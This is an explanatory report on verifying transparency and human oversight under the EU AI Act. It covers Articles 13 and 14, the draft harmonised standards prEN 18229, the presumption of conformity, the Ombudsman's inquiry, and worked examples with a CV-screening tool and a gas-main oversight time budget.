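# Verifying transparency and human oversight in conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

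## The legal requirements and the draft standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, imposes few requirements on most systems, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for their users to interpret their output, and under Article 14, people must be able to oversee them effectively.

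Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show that it meets these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that specify what the assessment should check. Some checks are easy, such as whether there is a stop button on the screen. It is harder to check whether people can supervise the system effectively, because that depends on the people as much as on the software, and the provider has to judge it before the system has any customers.

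### Which systems, and who is responsible

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is through product safety law. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that this covers a system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product. Annex I of the EU AI Act lists the relevant product laws. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and border control.

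In 2026 the EU legislators narrowed the first route. Under Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, a system is a safety component only if the provider's stated purpose for it is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count, even inside a regulated product.

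A CV-screening tool, for example, falls under the second route. Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications, scores each one against the vacancy and gives the recruiter a ranked list. A hospital buys it to hire nurses. The software company is the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* defines as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

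The overseer is the recruiter who works with the list and whose job is to watch over the tool. "Overseer" is a short form used here for convenience. The Act uses only a long phrase about natural persons assigned to human oversight, and the draft standard uses "designated person".

Article 13 is about what the hospital needs to know and does not address the applicants. Article 50 separately covers telling people that they are interacting with an AI system, whether or not the system is high-risk.

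### Article 13: output that deployers can interpret

The core requirement of Article 13 is that a system's operation be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", as quoted in *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) by VDE, the German electrical engineering association. The test is therefore what deployers can do with the output.

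Engineers often use the word "transparency" differently. VDE also cites ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, an international technical report that defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". A provider that published all its source code and training data would be highly transparent by that definition. The hospital's recruiter might still not know whether a score of 71 is a probability, a percentile or a count of matching keywords, in which case the system would fail the test in Article 13.

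The second paragraph of the article adds a duty to supply instructions for use, in a digital or otherwise accessible format, and these must be concise, complete, correct and clear. The third paragraph lists their contents. In VDE's summary these include:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations
- any changes that the provider has planned in advance
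- the human oversight measures under Article 14
- hardware, operating and maintenance needs
- how the system keeps its logs

The four adjectives call for rather different checks. An assessor can compare the instructions with the list to see whether they are complete, and with the system's actual behaviour to see whether they are correct. Whether they are clear depends on the reader. Making the instructions more concise can make them less complete, and the text of the article gives no rule for balancing the two.

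### Article 14: effective oversight and five abilities

Most of the difficulty in verifying oversight comes from the wording of Article 14. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, begins with a general duty on providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

The second paragraph gives the purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, if the instructions require recruiters to read every application, a busy recruiter who rejects the bottom half of the list unread is misusing the system, and it is hard to argue that this was unforeseeable.

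Article 14(3) requires human oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can achieve this in two ways, alone or together. It can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that hides the ranking until the recruiter has opened the application. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter re-read a sample of the rejected applications.

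The fourth paragraph contains the five abilities. The system must reach the deployer in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Words that name a result | In the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | "properly understand", "duly monitor" | The recruiter knows that the tool reads scanned documents badly, and notices when a batch of them lands at the bottom |
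| (b) | Keep in mind the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias) | "remain aware" | The recruiter remembers how easy it is to agree with a ranked list |
| (c) | Interpret the output | "correctly interpret" | The recruiter knows what a score of 71 means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | "in any particular situation" | The recruiter can invite an applicant whom the tool placed last |
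| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure | "halt in a safe state" | The recruiter can stop a run halfway without rejection letters going out |

Points (d) and (e) describe powers. An assessor can test whether the controls work, though a working override button is weak evidence that a recruiter will know when to press it. Points (a) and (c) describe what a person knows. Adverbs such as "correctly" imply that a person can also interpret a score wrongly, so in principle an assessor could count the mistakes. Point (b) mentions only awareness of automation bias, and a recruiter can be fully aware of that bias and still go along with the list every time.

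Two phrases in Article 14 limit the provider's duty. The provider must *enable* the overseer, so a software company is not in breach merely because a recruiter never looks at the screen. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" also leaves room to argue about how much the provider must do for a given system. Article 14 sets no thresholds for how many errors an overseer should catch, how quickly, or how often a misreading is tolerable.

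The article's only number is in its fifth paragraph, on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Performance, process and design requirements

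A standard has to turn phrases like "correctly interpret" into something a provider can do and an assessor can check. There are broadly three ways to do this, and passing means something different in each.

A performance requirement states a measurable result that a system must achieve. For the CV-screening tool, it might be that after the standard training, recruiters must correctly state what the score means in at least 18 of 20 test applications (the numbers are invented). If they do so in only 11, the tool fails, however carefully the company designed it.

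A process requirement sets out steps that the provider must take and record, regardless of the result. The company might have to study how recruiters read the scores, decide what to change and keep a written record. It can do all of this carefully, meet the requirement and sell the tool even if recruiters still misread the scores.

A design requirement calls for a feature, such as a screen that shows, next to each score, which parts of the application raised or lowered it. The assessor can check whether the feature is there by looking at the screen, but this doesn't establish whether it helps anyone.

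All three examples start from the words "correctly interpret" in Article 14(4)(c). The law largely leaves standards writers to choose among them, and that choice determines how much a finding of conformity can show about human oversight once the system is in use.

The drafts mix different kinds of requirements, sometimes on the same page. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* reproduces an extract from the draft standard on logging. Clause 5.2.1 is a design requirement that the system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. Clause 5.2.2 is a process requirement that the provider must determine how much traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose and evaluate the hazardous situations it has identified. Further duties depend on the results. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for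 someone to identify the harm and trace its origin.

### One draft becomes three

The draft standards are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. They are voluntary, but following one can give a provider a legal presumption that its system complies. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the request covers ten areas, including transparency and human oversight. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

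Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, at first put logging, transparency and human oversight into one document. That was still the plan in February 2026, when the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the working group had sent its final version to the Commission. Within weeks the document was split. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the Serbian standards institute registered a new Part 3, titled "Transparency and human oversight", on 11 March. By July, Luxembourg's list of current projects, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), had separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight.

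The numbering of the draft standards is confusing because "prEN 18229-2" has been reassigned ("prEN" marks a European standard still in draft). Until early 2026, the number referred to a draft on accuracy and robustness, but it now refers to one on transparency. DIN's project entry from May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, still uses the number in its earlier sense.

| Number | Subject until early 2026 | Subject since mid-2026 | Latest known stage |
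|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging | In enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Draft |
| prEN 18229-3 | None; briefly "Transparency and human oversight" from March | Human oversight | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |

In older commentary, the title and date are therefore more reliable than the number. For example, a 2025 article on "prEN 18229-1" may well be about human oversight. The page headers of the logging draft also misprint its number as 18226-1.

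In an enquiry, the national standards bodies circulate a draft for public comment and vote on it. The German standards body, DIN, published the draft of the human oversight part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced a result, and the European Parliament's research service listed the draft as still in development on 21 October. VDE was still describing the transparency part as a draft on 3 November, and there seems to be no public record of an enquiry on it.

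Drafters normally revise a standard in response to the enquiry comments before it goes to a formal vote. To save time on the delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional rule under which they skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and deal with the comments in the next version. If that rule extends to the parts split off in 2026, a weakness pointed out in September could still be in the first published edition.

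A negative result would delay the draft but probably not end it. EN 18286, the standard on quality management systems, failed its enquiry in January 2026, falling short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote. It drew 1,288 comments. It still came out later that year, and as of 21 October it was the only requested standard that the Parliament's research service counted as published.

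### When the duties apply

The late standards are one reason why Articles 13 and 14 do not bind anyone yet. Under the original timetable, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied by 2 August 2026 and all the Act's rules by 2 August 2027. The legislators moved these dates in the Digital Omnibus, and recital 2 of that law gives the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason. The Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

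The rules for Annex III systems, including the CV-screening tool, now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. The Parliament's research service and artificialintelligenceact.eu both give these dates, and the latter cites Article 113(c) of the amended Act.

iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the logging part, which entered its enquiry two months before the human oversight part. That would give a provider of a CV-screening tool only about six months between the finished text and the day the law applies.

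## What the presumption of conformity establishes

The delay matters because a harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission has cited it, meaning that it has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities must then presume that a high-risk system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

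With such a standard, the company that sells the CV-screening tool would have to show that the tool meets the relevant clauses, rather than prove directly that recruiters can "correctly interpret" its scores. What the hospital can infer from this about its recruiters depends on what the clauses require and whether the people who approved them judged well.

### From the request to the presumption

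There are six steps on the way to a presumption, and nobody looks at an individual product until the fifth.

| Step | Who acts | What they decide | Do they examine the individual product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | Which subjects the standards must cover, and what they must contain | No |
| Drafting | CEN and CENELEC | What each clause requires | No |
| Assessment of the standard | Commission | Whether the clauses satisfy the legal requirements they are meant to cover | No |
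| Citation | Commission | Whether to give the standard legal effect | No |
| Use | Provider, sometimes with a notified body | Whether the system meets the clauses | Yes |
| Presumption | Nobody; it follows by law | Nothing further | No |

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871. It replaced the May 2023 request and gave CEN and CENELEC a little over two months to finish. It expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the publication date iTeh Standards lists for the logging part. If the part on human oversight is just as late, the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace the request.

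CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their experts write the standards. In February 2026 the European Commission had seven officials registered as observers in the AI committee, JTC 21. They explain the law to the drafters and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft. The drafters' choices are not purely technical. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the drafters would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems so that people are adequately protected.

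The Commission held a trial run of its assessment in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that complies.

Following a standard has no legal effect until the standard is cited. The engineering news site Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first citation under the request, that of EN 18286 on quality management. The parts on transparency and human oversight are still drafts, so no provider can yet claim a presumption of conformity with Article 13 or Article 14 by following them.

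### Annex ZA and the inference

A table at the back of each harmonised standard lists the legal requirements and, next to each, the clauses meant to cover it. The table is called Annex Z in the Commission's request, and CEN and CENELEC usually label it Annex ZA.

The European Commission set rules against overstating what a standard covers. Annex Z must show which relevant requirements the standard leaves out or covers only in part. A clause that merely refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the requirements addressed there. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. This could matter for "transparency", which engineers often use in a different sense.

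The presumption covers only the requirements for which this table lists clauses. If the annex listed clauses for the override control but none for automation bias, a provider could follow the whole standard and still have no presumption of conformity with Article 14(4)(b).

Suppose that a future standard has a clause 7.2 on the display of scores (the number is invented). The reasoning behind the presumption would then be:

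1. The CV-screening tool meets clause 7.2.
2. Annex ZA lists clause 7.2 as covering Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting the output correctly, and the Commission has cited the standard.
3. The tool is therefore presumed to meet Article 14(4)(c).

Someone has to check each new product against clause 7.2, but does not have to check again whether meeting that clause is enough for Article 14(4)(c). The drafters propose that link when they fill in the annex, and the Commission accepts it when it cites the standard. The link then holds for recruitment tools, exam-marking software, border-control systems and future products.

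Since 1985, EU product law has set essential requirements in legislation and left the technical detail to standards. This division means that a small company doesn't have to reinterpret the law every time it sells a product, and two assessors are less likely to reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

The model is easiest to defend for products that behave the same way wherever they are used. A steel cable that holds a certain load in one building will hold it in the next. Human oversight depends more on the user and the circumstances, because the same display might be clear to a recruiter with an hour to spare and confusing to a border guard at the end of a night shift. A single judgement covering all such systems is therefore more likely to be wrong about some of them.

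In its request, the Commission accepts that a standard cannot always account for each intended purpose, and asks for at least a range of solutions that the manufacturer can assess and implement. This is sensible, but the provider then decides which solution suits its product, and the presumption also covers that decision.

### When the clause prescribes only a process

How much the presumption of conformity relies on the Commission's general judgement depends on what clause 7.2 requires. If the clause sets a performance requirement, such as the earlier example of 18 correct answers out of 20, a finding of conformity includes a test result for people using this particular tool. Some doubt remains because test conditions differ from a working day in a hospital, but the evidence at least concerns the ability named in the law.

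If a standard sets a design requirement, such as an explanation next to each score, the presumption of conformity relies on the Commission and the drafters being right that such explanations generally help.

The gap can be even wider with a process requirement. Suppose that clause 7.2 requires the company to study how recruiters read the scores, decide what to change and keep a record. In the study, recruiters read 11 of 20 scores correctly. The company rewrites the label beside the score and records the change. This meets the clause, which doesn't require a test of the new label, so the tool is legally presumed to enable its overseers to interpret the output correctly. The new label may have solved the problem, but the only measurement in the file was taken before the change, when recruiters misread 9 of the 20 scores.

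In this case, all the evidence about the product concerns the steps the company took. The belief that recruiters can read the scores rests on a general assumption that providers who take such steps usually produce readable systems. That assumption may well be true, but a finding of conformity adds no evidence for it.

A process requirement can be stricter than this. The clause could require the provider to set a pass mark suited to the system's risks, justify it, test against it and keep the product off the market until it passes. Providers would choose their own marks, so two conforming products might have been held to quite different levels. But the tool could fail the test, and an assessor could object that 11 out of 20 is too low a mark for software that decides who gets an interview. Such a requirement may be the most that one standard for every kind of high-risk system can reasonably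 impose.

### What the Commission asked for in 2025

The Commission's standardisation request leaves open which type of specification harmonised standards should use. The Commission described the standards as "performance-based" in a recital, but in the annex containing the requirements it allowed specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based".

The Commission also asked for methods of verification, validation and testing, and "objectively verifiable criteria" for assessing compliance, but only "where applicable". Its request does not define when they are applicable, so the drafters decide first, and the Commission can disagree when it assesses the standard. Drafters who doubt that anyone can reliably measure a recruiter's understanding could leave out a test and argue that they had followed the request.

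The subject-specific part of the request has just two sentences on human oversight. One asks for specifications on the subject, and the other requires them to cover all the elements of Article 14 comprehensively. The part on accuracy is much fuller:

| | Human oversight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All elements of Article 14 | Support for Article 15(3), with specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy |
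| Definition of the quality | None | The system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed |
| Measurement by the provider | Not mentioned | Providers must select, declare, measure and validate metrics and levels |
| Metrics for particular kinds of system | Not mentioned | Required where justified, against suitably defined levels |

The Commission uses the same short formula for oversight as for most other subjects, including transparency. Accuracy is the exception, so it would be unfair to say that the Commission neglected oversight in particular. The formula can also be demanding. Article 14 includes the words "correctly interpret", and one could argue that a standard must provide a way to tell correct from incorrect interpretation to cover all the Article's elements. But the drafters of the oversight standard have to derive a measurement requirement from the law, whereas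 the drafters of the accuracy standard are explicitly told to make providers measure something.

The general part of the annex refers readers to the sections on oversight and accuracy for specific requirements on "vertical specifications", which are rules for particular sectors or uses, but the section on oversight contains none. They may have been lost during the revision. That section would have been the natural place to ask for, say, a test designed for recruitment tools.

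In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief on what the standards should look like. The JRC accepted that a standard may not be able to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system, but it expected clear requirements on how providers select, implement and test those measures. It also expected that applying those requirements would lead to "verifiable outcomes".

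The JRC also wanted the standards to define criteria for testing whether oversight measures prevent or reduce risks, "involving natural persons as required". The phrase most naturally means that people should take part in the tests when the measure depends on them. For the CV-screening tool, this would mean having recruiters use it during testing, which goes well beyond checking that the override button works.

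This is close to the stricter kind of process requirement, in which the provider chooses the measure but has to test its effect. The brief has no legal force, and when the Commission adopted the new request in June 2025, it left the brief's language on testing out of the section on oversight. The drafters may still have learned of the expectation from JRC staff, who took part in the review of the drafts in February 2025.

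The European Commission plans to use a checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, for its final assessment. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an "objectively verifiable manner". The standard's requirements should concern the product's design and properties, and should not be addressed to a company or its competence and resources.

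If the Commission applied these criteria strictly, they would keep many process requirements out of cited standards. It has not been that strict so far. It cited EN 18286, which covers the provider's own organisation, but the law requires providers to have a quality management system, and a standard for such a system could hardly avoid covering how the provider is organised. The case is less clear for a clause requiring a provider to train overseers or study how they behave, and it is hard to predict how the Commission will treat one.

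### Challenging the presumption

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale and can overturn the presumption of conformity for a particular system. Under Article 79 of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies. If it does not, the authority can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, such as a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority under Article 85.

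The Act allows for flaws in the standards themselves. When an authority reports a non-compliant system to the Commission and the other member states, it must indicate the cause, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards as one possibility. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

How hard it is to challenge the presumption depends on the clause in the standard. If the clause requires 18 correct readings out of 20, the authority can repeat the test with other recruiters. If it requires a study and a record, the authority can check whether the provider did the study. A provider that did has met the standard, so the authority must argue from Article 14 itself, which sets no threshold, that recruiters misread too many scores. A vague standard is therefore easier for a provider to meet and harder for an authority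 to use against it. The authority's best evidence might be the provider's own study, which someone at the authority would have to read.

Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to a cited standard itself, under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's standardisation law, if they think it does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, keep it with restrictions or withdraw it.

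A withdrawal ends the presumption for every provider that relied on the standard. A restriction might be more useful where only one clause is weak. The Commission could, for example, leave the standard in place but declare that clause 7.2 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14(4)(c). Hospitals, job applicants and campaign groups cannot start this procedure and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

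### Providers without a cited standard

A provider may also meet Article 14 without applying a cited standard. Annex IV of the Act then requires its technical documentation, the file that assessors examine, to describe in detail the solutions the provider adopted instead and to list any other standards and specifications it used.

Demonstrating compliance without a standard can produce better evidence about oversight than following one would. A company that tests its tool on 40 recruiters, publishes the error rate and fixes what went wrong has shown more about oversight than one that only keeps the records a process clause requires. But the first company takes on more legal risk, because an authority might read "correctly interpret" more strictly than the company did. Without a cited standard, providers of some biometric systems also cannot carry out the conformity assessment alone.

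The European Ombudsman said that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for companies to demonstrate compliance with product safety law. If the standard on human oversight is not ready by December 2027, every provider of an Annex III system will have to demonstrate compliance without it.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications and adopt them as binding legislation. As adopted in 2024, the article allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that don't comply with the request or that pay too little attention to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable cited standard, and none expected within a reasonable period. A system that meets the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. Common specifications are less voluntary than a standard, because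 a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans for common specifications, although CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline. It was considering guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance might help a provider decide what to test, but following it would not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

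### The Ombudsman's inquiry and access to the standards

The judgement that a clause is good enough binds many later cases, so it matters who makes it and who can inspect it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the drafting. It argued that the Commission should make CEN and CENELEC publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings.

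The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. In its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice had held that the Commission must subject the drafters' work to "detailed monitoring".

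In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the charge of domination, though a head count does not show who writes the clauses. The Commission has no record of the experts' professional affiliations, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude AI providers whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

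Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the substance of the standards is meaningfully reviewed before approval. She also made a series of suggestions for more openness, and the European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), took its headline from them. Her finding concerns how the Commission supervises the work. She had no finished standard on human oversight to examine, and it was not her role to decide whether its clauses are adequate.

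The public has a right to see the finished text. In case C-588/21 P, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the Court of Justice ruled on 5 March 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission noted in its 2025 request that the AI standards may be subject to access requests on this basis.

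The Commission holds that the ruling applies to a standard only after it has been cited. A standard has no legal effect before then, so the Commission considers that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of the law, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

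Once the Commission cites the standard on human oversight, a job applicant will be able to request its text and check whether clause 7.2 requires a test or only a record. If it requires only a record, the minutes might explain why, but they would remain confidential under the Commission's current position.

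## What the draft human oversight standard asks for and which clauses can be tested

Until the Commission cites the human oversight standard, most people who want to read it have to buy the draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN sells from €105.20. DIN publishes the contents list for free, and anyone without the draft has to infer most of its content from the headings.

A clause's heading gives its topic but doesn't show whether the clause uses "shall", which marks a requirement in a standard, or "should", which marks a recommendation. The draft contains both, since BSI, the British standards body, gives its scope as "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance". Headings also give no thresholds, so clause 5.2.2, "Reaction timeframe", might set a limit in seconds or only list time as something for the provider to consider.

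Only one heading in the list contains the word "testing", that of clause 5.5.2 on automation bias. The only annex is Annex ZA, the table of legal requirements, so there is no annex of test methods. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) gave an outline in February, when oversight was still part of the combined draft. It named five topics, none of which was testing: risk management, technical implementation, measures for deployers, remote biometric identification and the instructions for use.

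### The clauses and the evidence for each

The kinds of requirement in this table are inferences from the headings, and the full text could put some clauses in a different group.

| Clause | Likely kind | Evidence an assessor would see | Could a system fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1 Risk scenarios | Process | A list of ways the system could cause harm | Only if the list is missing or has obvious gaps |
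| 5.2.2 Reaction timeframe | Process; performance if people must meet the time | A calculation of the time available, perhaps with measured delays | Yes, if the measured times have to fit |
| 5.2.3 Selection and documentation of measures | Process | The chosen measures and the reasons for them | Only if the record is incomplete |
| 5.2.4 Technical infeasibility of real-time intervention | Process | An argument that nobody could act in time, and a substitute measure | Yes, if the assessor shows that someone could |
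| 5.2.5 Overload and conflict | Process; performance if there is a workload limit | A workload estimate, perhaps a trial with several alerts at once | Yes, if there is a limit |
| 5.2.6 Review of oversight assignments | Process | Dates and results of reviews | Only if there was no review |
| 5.3.2 Retrospective review | Design and process | Logs, a review screen, a sampling plan | Yes, if the logs are too thin to reconstruct a decision |
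| 5.3.3 Alert-triggered intervention | Design; performance if alerts must reach a set reliability | The alerts raised when testers introduce faults | Yes |
| 5.3.4 Continuous monitoring | Design | A live display and its delay | Yes for the display, hardly for the person's attention |
| 5.4 Deployer-implemented measures | Process | Written specifications for the deployer | Mostly on paper |
| 5.5.1 Awareness of automation bias | Process or design | Training text or a warning on the screen | Only if it is missing |
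| 5.5.2 Testing for automation bias | Process; performance if there is a pass mark | A test report | Only if there is a pass mark |
| 5.6 Interpretation of outputs | Design and process | Explanations, labels and training material | Only if they are missing, unless someone tests them |
| 5.7 Intervention functions | Design; performance if there is a time limit | Bench tests of each function | Yes |
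| 5.8 Remote biometric identification | Design and process | Attempts to use a match that nobody has confirmed | Yes |
| 6 Documentation | Process | Instructions for use and technical documentation | Only if they are incomplete or wrong |

The clauses on intervention functions, alerts and biometric checks are the easiest to test, because a tester can make the software malfunction and observe the result. A provider fails most of the other clauses by leaving something out of its documentation.

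The second group still has some value, because a provider that has to list risk scenarios may find and fix one it had overlooked. But the assessor has to judge from experience whether the list is good.

### How much time a person has

Clause 5.2 connects oversight to risk management. The provider presumably starts from a sequence of events that could end in harm, works out how long it takes, and picks a measure that lets a person interrupt it. This is the part of the draft best suited to calculation.

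Suppose an AI system keeps the pressure in a gas main within safe limits. Because of a fault it starts to raise the pressure, and a pipe could burst after 8 seconds. The overseer, in a control room, can close a valve. For the oversight to work, four delays have to fit into those 8 seconds:

detection + alert + human response + stopping ≤ time until harm

The human response includes noticing the alert, understanding it, deciding what to do and pressing the button. All the numbers below are invented.

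| Seconds | Typical response | Slow response | Second of two alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the fault | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alert reaches the screen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alert waits for the overseer | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Overseer responds | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Valve closes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Result if harm takes 8 seconds | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An engineer can measure the detection, alert and stopping times without participants, by injecting the fault and timing the equipment. Together they take 3 seconds here, which leaves the overseer 5 seconds to respond. Only the overseer's response needs a study with people, to measure how often trained overseers respond within 5 seconds.

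An average response time doesn't show whether overseers can respond in time, because a group that averages 4 seconds may include many people who sometimes need 6. Suppose the provider wants to be 95% confident that at least 95% of overseers respond in time. If it tests each participant once and nobody is late, it needs 59 participants, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If anyone is late, it needs more. A large manufacturer can afford this, but it is a considerable burden for a small one.

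Those participants would also know they were being tested. Someone who expects an alarm within the hour will probably react faster than an operator who hasn't seen one for months. A provider would therefore be wise to allow a margin for slower reactions in real use, or to hide the alarm among other tasks during the test.

The provider can also change only the machine. With a valve that closes in half a second, the total time is 7.5 seconds even with the 6-second response, so the system passes. This is often the cheaper fix, and an assessor can confirm it with a stopwatch.

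The last column of the table concerns clause 5.2.5, "Overload and conflict". The second alert arrives 1 second after the first, while the overseer is still busy, so it waits 3 seconds. A system that passes comfortably with one alert can therefore fail with two. Providers could test this by setting off several alerts together, but the heading doesn't specify how many an overseer should be able to handle. "Conflict" is less clear and could mean two alerts that call for opposite actions, or an overseer with another job to do at the same time.

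### When nobody could react in time

If the pipe could burst after 3 seconds, the machine's delays would take up all the available time, leaving none for an overseer to act. Clause 5.2.4 seems to be meant for such cases. The obvious substitute for an overseer is an automatic safeguard, such as a relief valve that opens by itself.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, accepts in its guide to human oversight that human participation in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks have to be. The guide is not binding, but its reasoning applies well to clause 5.2.4. A provider that gives up on real-time intervention should have to show that its other checks are stricter.

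An assessor can test a claim of infeasibility with the same budget, but it is more important to check whether the provider created the problem. Suppose the CV-screening tool sends rejection letters one second after it scores an application. No recruiter could intervene that quickly, so real-time oversight of the letters is in a sense infeasible. But the letters don't need to go out so fast, and a two-day delay would give the recruiter plenty of time. A standard that accepted "technically infeasible" without requiring a check of such design choices would reward the provider for building a system that nobody can oversee.

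Clause 5.2.6, "Review of oversight assignments", is harder to interpret from its heading. It may require the provider to revisit who oversees what when the system or its risks change. Whatever it requires, the evidence is likely to be a dated record.

### Three categories of oversight measure

Clause 5.3 sorts oversight measures by when a person gets involved. In retrospective review, someone checks decisions afterwards. In alert-triggered intervention, the system calls in a person when something looks wrong. In continuous monitoring, a person watches throughout.

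The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight during operation the most consequential, because a person can still review the system's behaviour and intervene. That is convincing for the gas main, but for the CV-screening tool, a review the next morning might be better than watching the scores appear, if the letters haven't gone out yet. A measure's category alone is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives.

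#### Retrospective review

A review depends on records, which the logging part of the standard covers. An assessor could pick ten past decisions and ask someone to reconstruct each from the logs. If the logs contain the score but not the version of the application that the tool read, the reviewer cannot tell whether the tool made a mistake.

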